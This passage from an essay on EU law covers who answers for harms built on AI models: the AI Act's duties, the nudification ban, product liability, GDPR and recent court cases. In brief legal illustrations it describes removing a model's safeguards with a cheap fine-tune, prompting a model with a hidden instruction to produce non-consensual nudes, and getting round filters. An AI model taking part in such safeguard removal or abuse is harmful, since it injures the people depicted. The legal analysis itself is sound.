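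The documentation is more useful to honest developers. If the provider warns in it that a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations, a toymaker can limit how long a child can chat with its talking bear. The warning also makes it harder for the toymaker to claim later that nobody told it about the problem.

Companies that publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A company that offers its model only through its own paid service can't use this exemption, because the European Commission regards paid access as making money from the model.

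### Models with systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. But the Commission won't accept the argument that good safeguards make the model harmless, because it treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not a reason for exemption.

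The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user might, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties continue as long as the model is in use.

The Act's duties on systemic risk come closer to requiring providers to police API customers, but they cover only large-scale dangers. A *systemic risk* must stem from the abilities of the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market, for example by threatening public health or fundamental rights. One fake nude in one school would not qualify, but millions produced by one model might, although its provider could object that much weaker models can make them too.

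### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific measures. The Code is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following it. Other companies have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

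The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and lists several measures that suit API access. A provider can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or initially limit the API to vetted customers and widen access as the provider learns how people use the model. Signatories must also keep monitoring for new risks after release. If a serious incident involving the model leads to someone's death, they must send the AI Office a first report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement.

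The chapter requires signatories always to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. Sexual deepfakes appear only in a longer list of risks to consider, so a provider could follow the chapter and still do little about apps that create fake nude images of real people.

The Code addresses misuse more directly on copyright. Signatories promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms and to take proportionate steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training material. These commitments apply even when the model runs inside another company's product. If a developer's poster app kept producing near-copies of film stills from the training data, the model provider could not leave the problem entirely to the developer.

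### When a developer becomes responsible for a high-risk system

The Act's strictest rules for finished products apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending, and safety components in some regulated products. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, arrange for human oversight and, before selling a system, assess whether it meets the rules.

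Article 25 prevents a firm from escaping these duties by starting with someone else's system. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, which means making a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance or its purpose
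- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

For example, a recruitment agency might set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The agency would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker would no longer have a provider's responsibilities for that version.

The maker would still have to help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, specifies that this involves providing documentation, information about known limits and failures, and access for testing. But the maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A company can therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, and it has good reason to do so whether or not it intends to enforce the restriction.

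A developer that builds its own hiring tool on an API is a provider from the start because the tool is its own product, so it doesn't need Article 25 to make it one. The developer must have a written agreement with the model provider about the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus introduced fines for companies that break these rules on cooperation, which may help a start-up negotiating with a much larger model provider.

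### The one-third test

Article 25 covers systems, but a developer who changes the model itself, such as by fine-tuning it, may become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it uses a threshold of whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

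Suppose the original model has 200 billion weights and its maker trained it on 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

A third of that is 4 × 10²⁴. To reach it, the developer would have to train the same model on more than 3 trillion additional tokens, which few companies could afford.

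Now suppose the developer wants to remove the model's safeguards. It writes 1,000 examples of the model obeying harmful requests, each 500 tokens long, and trains on them three times. That makes 1.5 million tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

This amount of computation is about 2 million times below the threshold. Even with a million examples, the developer would be more than 2,000 times below it. Fine-tuning can make a model follow harmful instructions, as the experiments on GPT-4 showed, and the amount of computation is a poor measure of how harmful the result is.

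If the developer doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. This is a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. The harmful fine-tune uses far less computation than either figure.

A developer that passes the test has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original model posed a systemic risk, in which case the developer also takes on the full safety duties for the modified model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the test as mainly preparation for the future.

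The Commission chose a high threshold partly to let most developers build on existing models without heavy paperwork. It also reasoned that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change a model's risks. This implies that the original provider should consider smaller modifications, including a cheap fine-tune that removes safeguards.

API access may strengthen that conclusion. The Commission says in a footnote that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, control over the weights may help to decide who modified it. The model provider normally keeps that control, so it might count as having made the change. The fine-tuned version would then remain the provider's own model, with all the duties that apply to the original. However, the guidelines don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

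### What applies in December 2026

Most of the Act was due to apply by August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards for those systems were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs until August 2028.

| Rule | Who mainly has to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Model provider | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
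| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | Downstream developer or deployer | In force since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | System provider | In force since August 2026, but older systems had until 2 December |
| Nudification ban | System provider, which may include a company selling API access | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring, including Article 25 | Mainly the downstream developer | From 2 December 2027 |
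| High-risk duties for regulated products, such as some toys | Mainly the product's maker | From 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission began enforcing the Act through the AI Office on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand documents from a model provider, test the model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act's rules for model providers up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

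A finished AI system may have a different supervisor from the model it is built on. If the same corporate group makes both, as with ChatGPT, the AI Office usually supervises both. If a separate developer builds an app on the model, a national authority normally supervises the app while the AI Office supervises the model. An investigation into one harmful picture may then require the two regulators to share information.

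### Whom does the nudification ban reach?

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December. It forbids companies from selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material.

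A company that sells or supplies such a system breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make this material, which regulators can judge partly from the company's advertisements. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without making significant technical changes to it, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must address foreseeable misuse, and the company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

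The explanatory part of the EU law lists possible safeguards, including cleaner training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and finished pictures, and channels for complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the best current practice and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Minnesota's law has no express exception for adequate safeguards. The EU ban also covers less. It allows nude pictures that the person has agreed to and any picture that shows no intimate parts or sexual activity, which would include the Speedo example from the Minnesota case.

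The ban clearly applies to downstream developers that sell apps, including honest developers. A retailer that adds a photo-editing feature to its website is a system provider. If it relies on the model provider's filters, it would be wise to check that they work.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to a company that sells only API access, because the ban covers AI *systems* and API customers normally pay for access to a *model*. The European Commission's guidelines treat the company that supplies the model as the model's provider and the developer that builds it into an app as the system's provider. The Act's original explanatory notes describe a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. Where the Omnibus mentions companies that keep control over their systems, it gives platforms and web interfaces as examples, not APIs.

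There are good arguments on the other side. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate output. A hosted image service with its own filters fits that definition, even if the customer reaches it through software. The Act also recognises *general-purpose AI systems* that other companies can integrate into their own systems. Cleaning the training data falls to whoever trains the model, so legislators seem to have expected model providers to take part.

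The broader reading seems more convincing for a model provider that runs the model behind its own filters and other software, as most large API services do, than for a company that publishes only the model's weights. Such a company can also argue that people who retrain its model are making a significant technical modification. The ban is only days old, so no court has decided any of this.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A marketing agency whose image tool produced a nude by accident would not break it, even if the tool's maker should have installed better filters.

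The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. Enforcement may be uneven at first. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

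### Should developers have more duties of their own?

The Act regulates developers mainly according to what their products are for. Modifying a model seldom creates duties by itself. Williams and colleagues ask whether lawmakers should impose duties on those who modify models.

The case for regulating developers too is that they can undo the model provider's safety work or give a model dangerous new abilities, so rules that apply only to the provider may achieve little. A developer also knows better than the provider who its customers are and what it has promised them.

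The case against requiring developers to document what they have done with a model starts with how many developers there are. If each of Azure OpenAI's 18,000 customers spent one working week on this, the total would be about 400 years of work, most of it on harmless products. Regulators could check only a fraction of the documents. Small firms might give up useful projects, while a developer planning an abusive app would ignore the requirement. Weak duties for developers might also lead model providers to spend less on safety.

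Williams and colleagues expect lawmakers will need to make model providers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting what customers can change. They think direct duties on developers may also be justified where developers could still make the risk unacceptable.

That order of priority makes sense for API access, because the provider can test every fine-tune on its own servers before letting the customer use it. It works much less well for models with downloadable weights, where duties on the developer may be the only ones left to enforce.

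The nudification ban shows that lawmakers can impose such duties without basing them on the amount of computation used in training. It applies to an abusive app whether its maker trained a model at great expense or only wrote a short prompt. But the Act has no similar ban on systems built to write malware or run scams. A developer who removes a model's safeguards for either purpose may break criminal law, but will usually have no duties as a model provider under the Act.

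### The photo app

Suppose the pupil and the classmate live in the EU. The app's maker has broken the nudification ban, because its advertisements show that undressing people is the app's intended purpose. The ban applies even though the firm is abroad and only wrote an instruction for the model without modifying it. The firm should also have put machine-readable marks on the pictures, which might have helped the classmate prove that hers was fake.

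The fine might not deter the firm much. If it is a small company with a turnover of €200,000, the maximum fine is 7% of that, or €14,000, and a European regulator would have to collect it abroad. An order to take the app off the EU market could be more effective, especially if app stores cooperated.

The pupil doesn't count as a deployer, because he used the app privately. He may have broken national criminal law, but he has no duties under the AI Act.

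The model provider has probably met its basic duties if it documented the model properly. Whether it broke the ban depends on whether its API service counts as an AI system and on how good its safeguards were. If the app's short hidden instruction reliably produced nudes and nothing checked the finished pictures, the safeguards were probably inadequate. If the provider ran a filter as good as any on the market and the app's maker found an ingenious way round it, the provider has a good defence for the first pictures.

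That defence would weaken if twelve earlier victims had complained. Their complaints would show that the misuse was repeatable, and the ban requires companies to correct misuse that people report. The provider wouldn't need to have wanted the app to succeed, though the US law on accomplices might require that. With a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €1.4 billion, a hundred thousand times the maximum for the firm that built the app.

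The classmate can complain to a regulator without hiring a lawyer. If the AI Office supervises the API service as a system, it can order the provider to keep its records, which could preserve the evidence if the order comes before the logs expire. But any fine the AI Office collects under the ban goes into the EU's budget, and the classmate's own remedies depend on national law.

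## Who compensates the victim under European law?

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so a victim in Europe has to claim compensation under other laws. From 9 December 2026 she may be able to use new EU rules on defective products, which don't require proof of negligence. These rules cover physical and psychological injury and property damage, but not humiliation or damage to reputation. For those harms she needs data protection law or national tort law.

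### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so victims sue under the national law that implements it. The 2024 directive replaces one from 1985 that left unclear whether software was a product.

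The directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the European Union corrected it in May 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. Someone hurt in 2027 by a model version that launched in November 2026 might have to rely on the old rules, unless the provider had since changed the model so much that it counted as a new product.

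Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws implementing the directive. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

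### The toy and the burnt shed

The directive fits the earlier talking toy example better than the photo app. The toy tells a child how to light matches, and the child burns down a neighbour's shed. The toymaker is the manufacturer of the toy, and the model provider is probably the manufacturer of a component.

Under the directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. A model provider therefore can't easily argue that API access is only a service, as it still can in the United States. Components also include *related services*, which are digital services without which a product can't perform one of its functions, such as the model a talking toy needs in order to talk. If a defective component makes the toy defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the toymaker.

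The model provider might object that the neighbour's complaint is about bad advice. Under the directive, information is not a product, and the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the old rules similarly in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The neighbour would reply that his complaint is about software without safeguards for children. He could cite the directive's explanatory notes, under which a company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. His argument seems better, but no court has yet ruled on it.

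A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the predictable behaviour of children. The toymaker therefore can't defend itself by saying that the child should not have asked about matches. A printed warning doesn't make a dangerous toy safe. But a product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so the neighbour can't prove a defect just by showing that a competitor's model had stricter filters.

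The model provider has a defence if it can prove that the toy's defect came from the toy's design or from instructions that the toymaker gave the provider. If the toymaker's system prompt told the model to answer every question fully, the defence could succeed because the prompt is part of the toy's design. The prompt may not count as instructions, since legislators may have been thinking of the specifications a manufacturer sends to a parts supplier rather than text that accompanies every API request. The defence would fail if the toymaker had used the model as the provider recommended.

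Another defence protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. It might cover an entirely new kind of jailbreak, but not one that researchers had already published. Countries may exclude this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

### When a developer changes the model

A developer who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Because this test doesn't depend on the amount of computation used, a fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards could qualify even if it falls far below the AI Act's one-third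 compute threshold.

The result may be different if the developer fine-tunes the model through an API. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A model provider that sells fine-tuning would therefore find it hard to argue that a defect arose after the model left its control.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a toymaker builds a hobbyist's free model into a toy it sells, the toymaker is liable for a defect in the model but the hobbyist isn't.

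### Getting and using evidence

The neighbour has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the company he is suing to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The company may have to compile evidence specially for the case, and judges can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. Judges must also protect trade secrets.

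If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the neighbour needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

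A company that lawfully deleted its logs after 30 days has none to disclose, and it hasn't necessarily refused to cooperate. The directive also leaves national law to decide when someone outside the lawsuit must hand over evidence. That could be a problem if the neighbour has sued only the toymaker and the model provider, but a cloud host has the only surviving record.

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. This helps victims who don't know whose model a product uses. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market.

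### Collecting from several companies

If both the toy and the model were defective, the toymaker and the model provider are jointly and severally liable. If the shed cost €12,000, the neighbour could collect the full amount from the model provider, which could then try to recover some or all of it from the toymaker under national law and their contract. An API contract can't reduce what either company owes the neighbour. Under the directive, a small software firm can agree with its customers that they won't seek reimbursement from it, but the big model providers are too large to use that rule.

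If a product's defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the company remains liable to the victim for all of it. The law's explanatory notes give the example of someone who exploits a product's security flaw. This rule weakens a model provider's usual defence that the user was the real wrongdoer, but it applies only if the victim can first prove a defect. A crime committed with a model doesn't by itself show that the model was defective.

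If the toymaker is outside the EU, like FoloToy in Singapore, the neighbour can sue the EU importer or the toymaker's authorised representative. If there is neither, he can sue a company that handles at least two of the toy's warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. As a last resort, a distributor is liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An online marketplace is liable on the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. These rules work well for goods that pass through a warehouse, but may be of little use against a developer who lets Europeans download an app directly from a foreign website.

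### The harms it leaves out

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, for example when software deletes someone's family photographs. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and damage to property used solely for business isn't covered.

Personal injury includes "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. According to the explanatory notes, a doctor has to certify the damage, which must affect the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. A girl who develops depression after classmates share a fake nude of her could meet this test, but one who is humiliated and dreads going to school could not meet it without a diagnosis. A victim with a covered injury can also claim for pain and suffering as far as national law allows.

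Invasion of privacy, discrimination and purely financial loss don't give rise to a claim on their own, and defamation isn't listed as covered damage either. A shopkeeper whom a chatbot falsely calls a fraud, or an applicant whom a biased hiring tool rejects, therefore has to claim under another law.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people suing under national rules on fault. It would have applied to any harm those rules covered, including discrimination and invasions of privacy. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it that October. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that dropping it would leave legal uncertainty.

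The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, sometimes before the victim had sued. It would also have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The victim would still have had to prove the fault, for example by showing that the company had broken a rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if proving the link would have been excessively difficult for the victim.

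The proposal would have helped the rejected job applicant most. A hiring tool is high-risk, the employer and its suppliers hold the evidence, and the applicant can't easily tell whether a flaw in the model led to her rejection. The proposal would have helped a victim of the photo app less. An image editor isn't normally high-risk, so the disclosure rules would not have helped her, and she can fairly easily show that a missing filter let a fake nude through. Her main difficulty is proving that the model provider did something wrong, which she would still have had to do under the proposal.

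### Data protection and national law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to compensation for financial and non-material harm, including distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the harm doesn't have to be serious, but the victim must prove that she suffered it. A picture of an identifiable person is personal data, so editing it without a legal basis breaches the GDPR even if it causes no medical injury.

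The GDPR distinguishes between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor*, which handles it on the controller's behalf. A controller involved in unlawful processing must compensate the victim unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm. A processor is liable only if it broke the rules for processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. In API contracts, model providers usually describe themselves as the developer's processor. A victim could argue that a provider which chooses its own filters and monitors traffic for its own purposes makes enough decisions to be a controller, whatever the contract calls it.

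National law fills much of the remaining gap. Most countries make people pay for harm they cause through fault, and a breach of the AI Act may help prove that fault. Many also protect *personality rights*, such as a person's reputation and control over her image. In Germany, a victim can get an injunction against a false statement without proving fault, but compensation for hurt feelings generally requires a serious violation.

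### Who answers for what a model generates?

European courts have mostly held companies responsible for what their AI products generate. In August 2025 Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of organisations that supposedly relied on state funding, including the German campaign group Campact, which denied receiving any. In September the regional court LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court held xAI responsible even though software had written the post, because xAI ran the account and had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there. xAI had submitted no evidence that the claim was true. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that the court had jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association.

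A Munich court rejected a fuller defence in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked a publisher and its subsidiary to subscription scams. Google argued that it was automatically displaying other people's information and should be liable only after learning of an obvious violation. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the court found that the summary was Google's own content, partly because it made claims that appeared in none of the search results. The court also thought Google could check a summary against the pages behind it. Like the Hamburg order, the ruling was interim.

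A business that puts a chatbot on its website can be liable too. A chatbot for a medical practice falsely told customers that its two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the business responsible under unfair competition law, and said it would be responsible even if the chatbot had been given only correct data, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The business may appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

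The courts have examined the user's role most closely in copyright cases. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court held in November 2025 that OpenAI was liable for the output because it controlled the process (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). A user who "provoked" an output could take over that control, but a simple request for a chorus did not. The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages, and OpenAI appealed the following month (MME, 2026).

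LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) records that GEMA's lawyers used both standard ChatGPT and custom versions whose instructions described the chatbot as an expert who could reproduce lyrics correctly and completely. A developer's system prompt works in much the same way, so the ruling suggests that a short instruction doesn't necessarily transfer responsibility from the company running the model.

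In July 2026 the same court also found the music generator Suno liable. LG München I (2026) records that GEMA's testers entered a song's full original lyrics, its title and a musical style, in one case 176 times. GEMA then chose the output that showed the infringement most clearly. The court ordered Suno to pay damages despite this amount of prompting.

None of these cases involved a model provider that only sold API access to an independent developer. The Hamburg court's reasoning would support holding the developer responsible, because it presents the output to the public. The reasoning in the OpenAI case would also support holding the model provider responsible, because it runs the model and can filter its output. A court could hold both companies responsible without contradicting either decision.

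### Does the hosting exemption cover generated output?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, protects companies that store information provided by their users. A host doesn't owe damages for illegal content unless it knew about the content, or about facts that made the illegality apparent, and failed to remove it quickly. Section 230 in the United States has no such exception.

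This rule fits generated output badly because, as with Section 230, the user often hasn't provided the part that makes the output unlawful. The Court of Justice has also denied the exemption to services whose active role gives them knowledge of the content or control over it. A model provider trains the model, sets the filters and generates the output.

The contrary argument is that the software responds automatically to what users supply, so the company, like a host, can't review everything in advance but can act on complaints. The reasoning behind China's notice rule is similar. TCI Law accepts the Munich court's conclusion but warns that a company liable without notice might stop its AI from saying anything negative about anyone, so people couldn't use it to check whether an email was a scam. The argument for the exemption is most convincing when the model adds little to what the user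 supplied.

Even a company that qualifies for the DSA's exemption can face an injunction, because the DSA expressly allows courts to order a host to end or prevent a violation. The exemption may not protect the company against privacy claims. *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, concerned a user's advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services. According to Tech Policy Press, the Court of Justice held that platforms can't use the DSA to avoid their duties under the GDPR.

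### The photo app

In the closest European case to the photo-app example, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, sued xAI and two companies behind X over Grok. On 9 March 2026, the companies' lawyers "categorically" denied that Grok could still make intimate pictures of real people without consent. On the same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a man into a video of him undressing.

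The Amsterdam District Court (2026) banned xAI from generating such pictures of people living in the Netherlands, and from generating child sexual abuse material there. xAI argued that users make the pictures and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the right company to prevent the abuse, whether or not it was also liable for the pictures. Offlimits had not asked for damages, so the court did not decide whether xAI must compensate anyone. The judge treated xAI as a controller under the GDPR because its privacy policy described it as one, but an API contract might not describe the model provider that way.

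The classmate could use the same reasoning to seek an injunction against the model provider, since it also controls what its image model will produce. To get money, she would probably do best to combine a GDPR claim with one based on fault. If twelve earlier victims had complained and the provider had kept the account open, she could argue that it was careless, without proving the intent that *Cox* requires in American copyright cases. If nobody had complained, she would have to show that reasonable filters or customer checks would have stopped the app. The provider might argue that the app's maker "provoked" the picture, but a one-line instruction that the model follows at once looks more like a simple prompt than a jailbreak.

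The Product Liability Directive would help her only if she had a diagnosed psychological injury and the product was new enough. She could then claim the cost of therapy, say €6,000. But she would have to prove that the model itself was defective, and the provider would blame the app's design and argue that deliberate abuse isn't the kind of foreseeable misuse the directive covers. Her claim is therefore weaker than that of the neighbour with the burnt shed, though a breach of the EU's nudification ban could strengthen it if a court treated the ban as a product safety rule.

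The Amsterdam court accepted jurisdiction over two American companies. A court in the classmate's country could probably accept jurisdiction over the app's maker too, because the harm occurred there. Collecting compensation abroad would still be hard, and the app may have no EU importer to sue instead. The model provider is more likely to have assets in the EU. OpenAI, for example, offers ChatGPT in Europe through an Irish company.

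If the classmate won an injunction in the Netherlands and the provider ignored it, she might also receive money from penalties. The Amsterdam court set penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each company, and made them payable to Offlimits, not to the state.

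## Which liability rule gives the model provider reason to invest in safety?

A liability rule decides who compensates the victim, and it also affects what companies do before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for misuse has a reason to prevent it. Economists compare liability rules on this basis using a standard method that the legal scholar Steven Shavell set out in 1987.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises his theory that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the *expected harm* (a harm's size multiplied by its probability) at the lowest cost. Under this theory, if several parties can each reduce it, any that faces no liability will tend to do too little. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the research institute LawAI, similarly advises lawmakers that a policy works better the more precisely they identify the harm and the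 actor best placed to prevent it.

The aim is to minimize the sum of the cost of precautions and the expected harm that remains. This means putting a price on harms such as a child's humiliation, which many people will find distasteful. But a company that decides how much to spend on filters already weighs such harms against money, at least implicitly.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a downstream developer builds an app on a model provider's API. If neither company takes precautions, there is a 4% chance each year that someone will misuse the app and cause $1,000,000 of harm. The provider can install a filter for $10,000, which cuts the risk to 1%. The developer can check its users for $15,000, which cuts the risk to 2%. With both precautions, the risk is 0.5%.

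| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Developer's check only | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Filter and check | $25,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Provider's filter only | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The filter alone is cheapest. Adding the check would cost $15,000 and reduce the expected harm by only $5,000.

Assume for now that liability is strict and that victims can always prove their case. Suppose only the developer is liable, and it has $100,000, so it can't lose more than that however large the judgment. If it does nothing, it expects to pay 4% of $100,000, or $4,000. The check would cost $15,000 and save it only about $2,000, so the developer skips it. It wouldn't pay the provider to install the filter either, because with so little to lose, the filter is worth only $3,000 to it. Neither company acts,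 and victims bear $36,000 of the $40,000 expected harm.

Now suppose the developer can pay the whole judgment. It expects to lose $40,000 if it does nothing and $35,000 if it runs the check. With the provider's filter, it would expect to pay victims $10,000, so it would offer up to $25,000 for the filter. The provider would accept anything above $10,000. If they settle on $17,500, their contract corrects for the law having made the less suitable company liable, and each company is $7,500 better off than if the developer had run the check.

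This argument, which the economist Ronald Coase made famous in 1960, depends on the companies being able to bargain cheaply. The developer has to know that a filter is possible and what it would be worth, and the provider has to be willing to negotiate, which is unlikely if the developer accepted standard terms with a click. If they can't bargain, the developer runs its own check, and the total cost is $15,000 higher than necessary.

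If only the provider is liable and it can pay, it installs the filter without negotiating with anyone, because the filter reduces its total cost from $40,000 to $20,000. The developer does nothing, which is the right result on these figures. It would be the wrong result if the check cost $3,000, because using both precautions would then bring the total down to $18,000. But a developer with no liability would have no reason to spend the $3,000. The provider could offer the developer a $4,000 discount for running the check, if it could verify that the developer was running it.

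Under joint and several liability, if the developer has only $100,000, the provider must pay at least the other $900,000. It expects to lose $36,000 without the filter and $19,000 with it, so it installs the filter.

This rule is less reliable when both companies can pay, because the one that pays the victim can usually recover part of the money from the other. Each company will then consider only its own final share. The filter costs $10,000 and would save the two companies $30,000 between them. If the provider's share is half, it saves $15,000 and the filter is worth installing. If its share is 30%, it saves only $9,000 and the filter is not. The developer, with the other 70%, would save only $14,000 by running its $15,000 check, so neither company acts unless they bargain. If the developer indemnifies the provider and can afford to honour the indemnity, the provider's share falls to zero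 and it has no reason of its own to install the filter.

### Developers who can't pay

The most serious problem with making only developers liable is that a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes. In the example, a developer would need about $333,000 in assets for the filter to be worth $10,000 to it, even if negotiating cost nothing. Many small firms that open API accounts probably have less than that.

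The example assumes an honest developer that would prefer no misuse. The maker of the photo app is an even harder case because it earns its money from misuse, so an effective check would end its business. Liability could deter it by making the app unprofitable, but only if a court could reach its assets.

Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer covering the full $1,000,000 would have to charge at least $40,000 a year for the app without precautions, but could charge little more than $10,000 with the filter, so the developer would have as much reason to use the filter as a rich company does. Some developers of useful apps might not be able to afford the premium. Insurers also generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so the photo app's maker couldn't buy this insurance honestly.

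Making the provider liable can work even when the developer is better placed to prevent the harm, as long as the provider can pay a judgment and influence the developer. Suppose the filter costs $35,000 and the check costs $5,000. The check alone is now cheapest, at a total cost of $25,000. A developer with $100,000 still wouldn't run it, because doing so would save the developer only about $2,000. But a liable provider would expect to save $20,000 if the developer ran the check, so it could pay for the check or make it a condition of access.

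### Character.AI's bankruptcy

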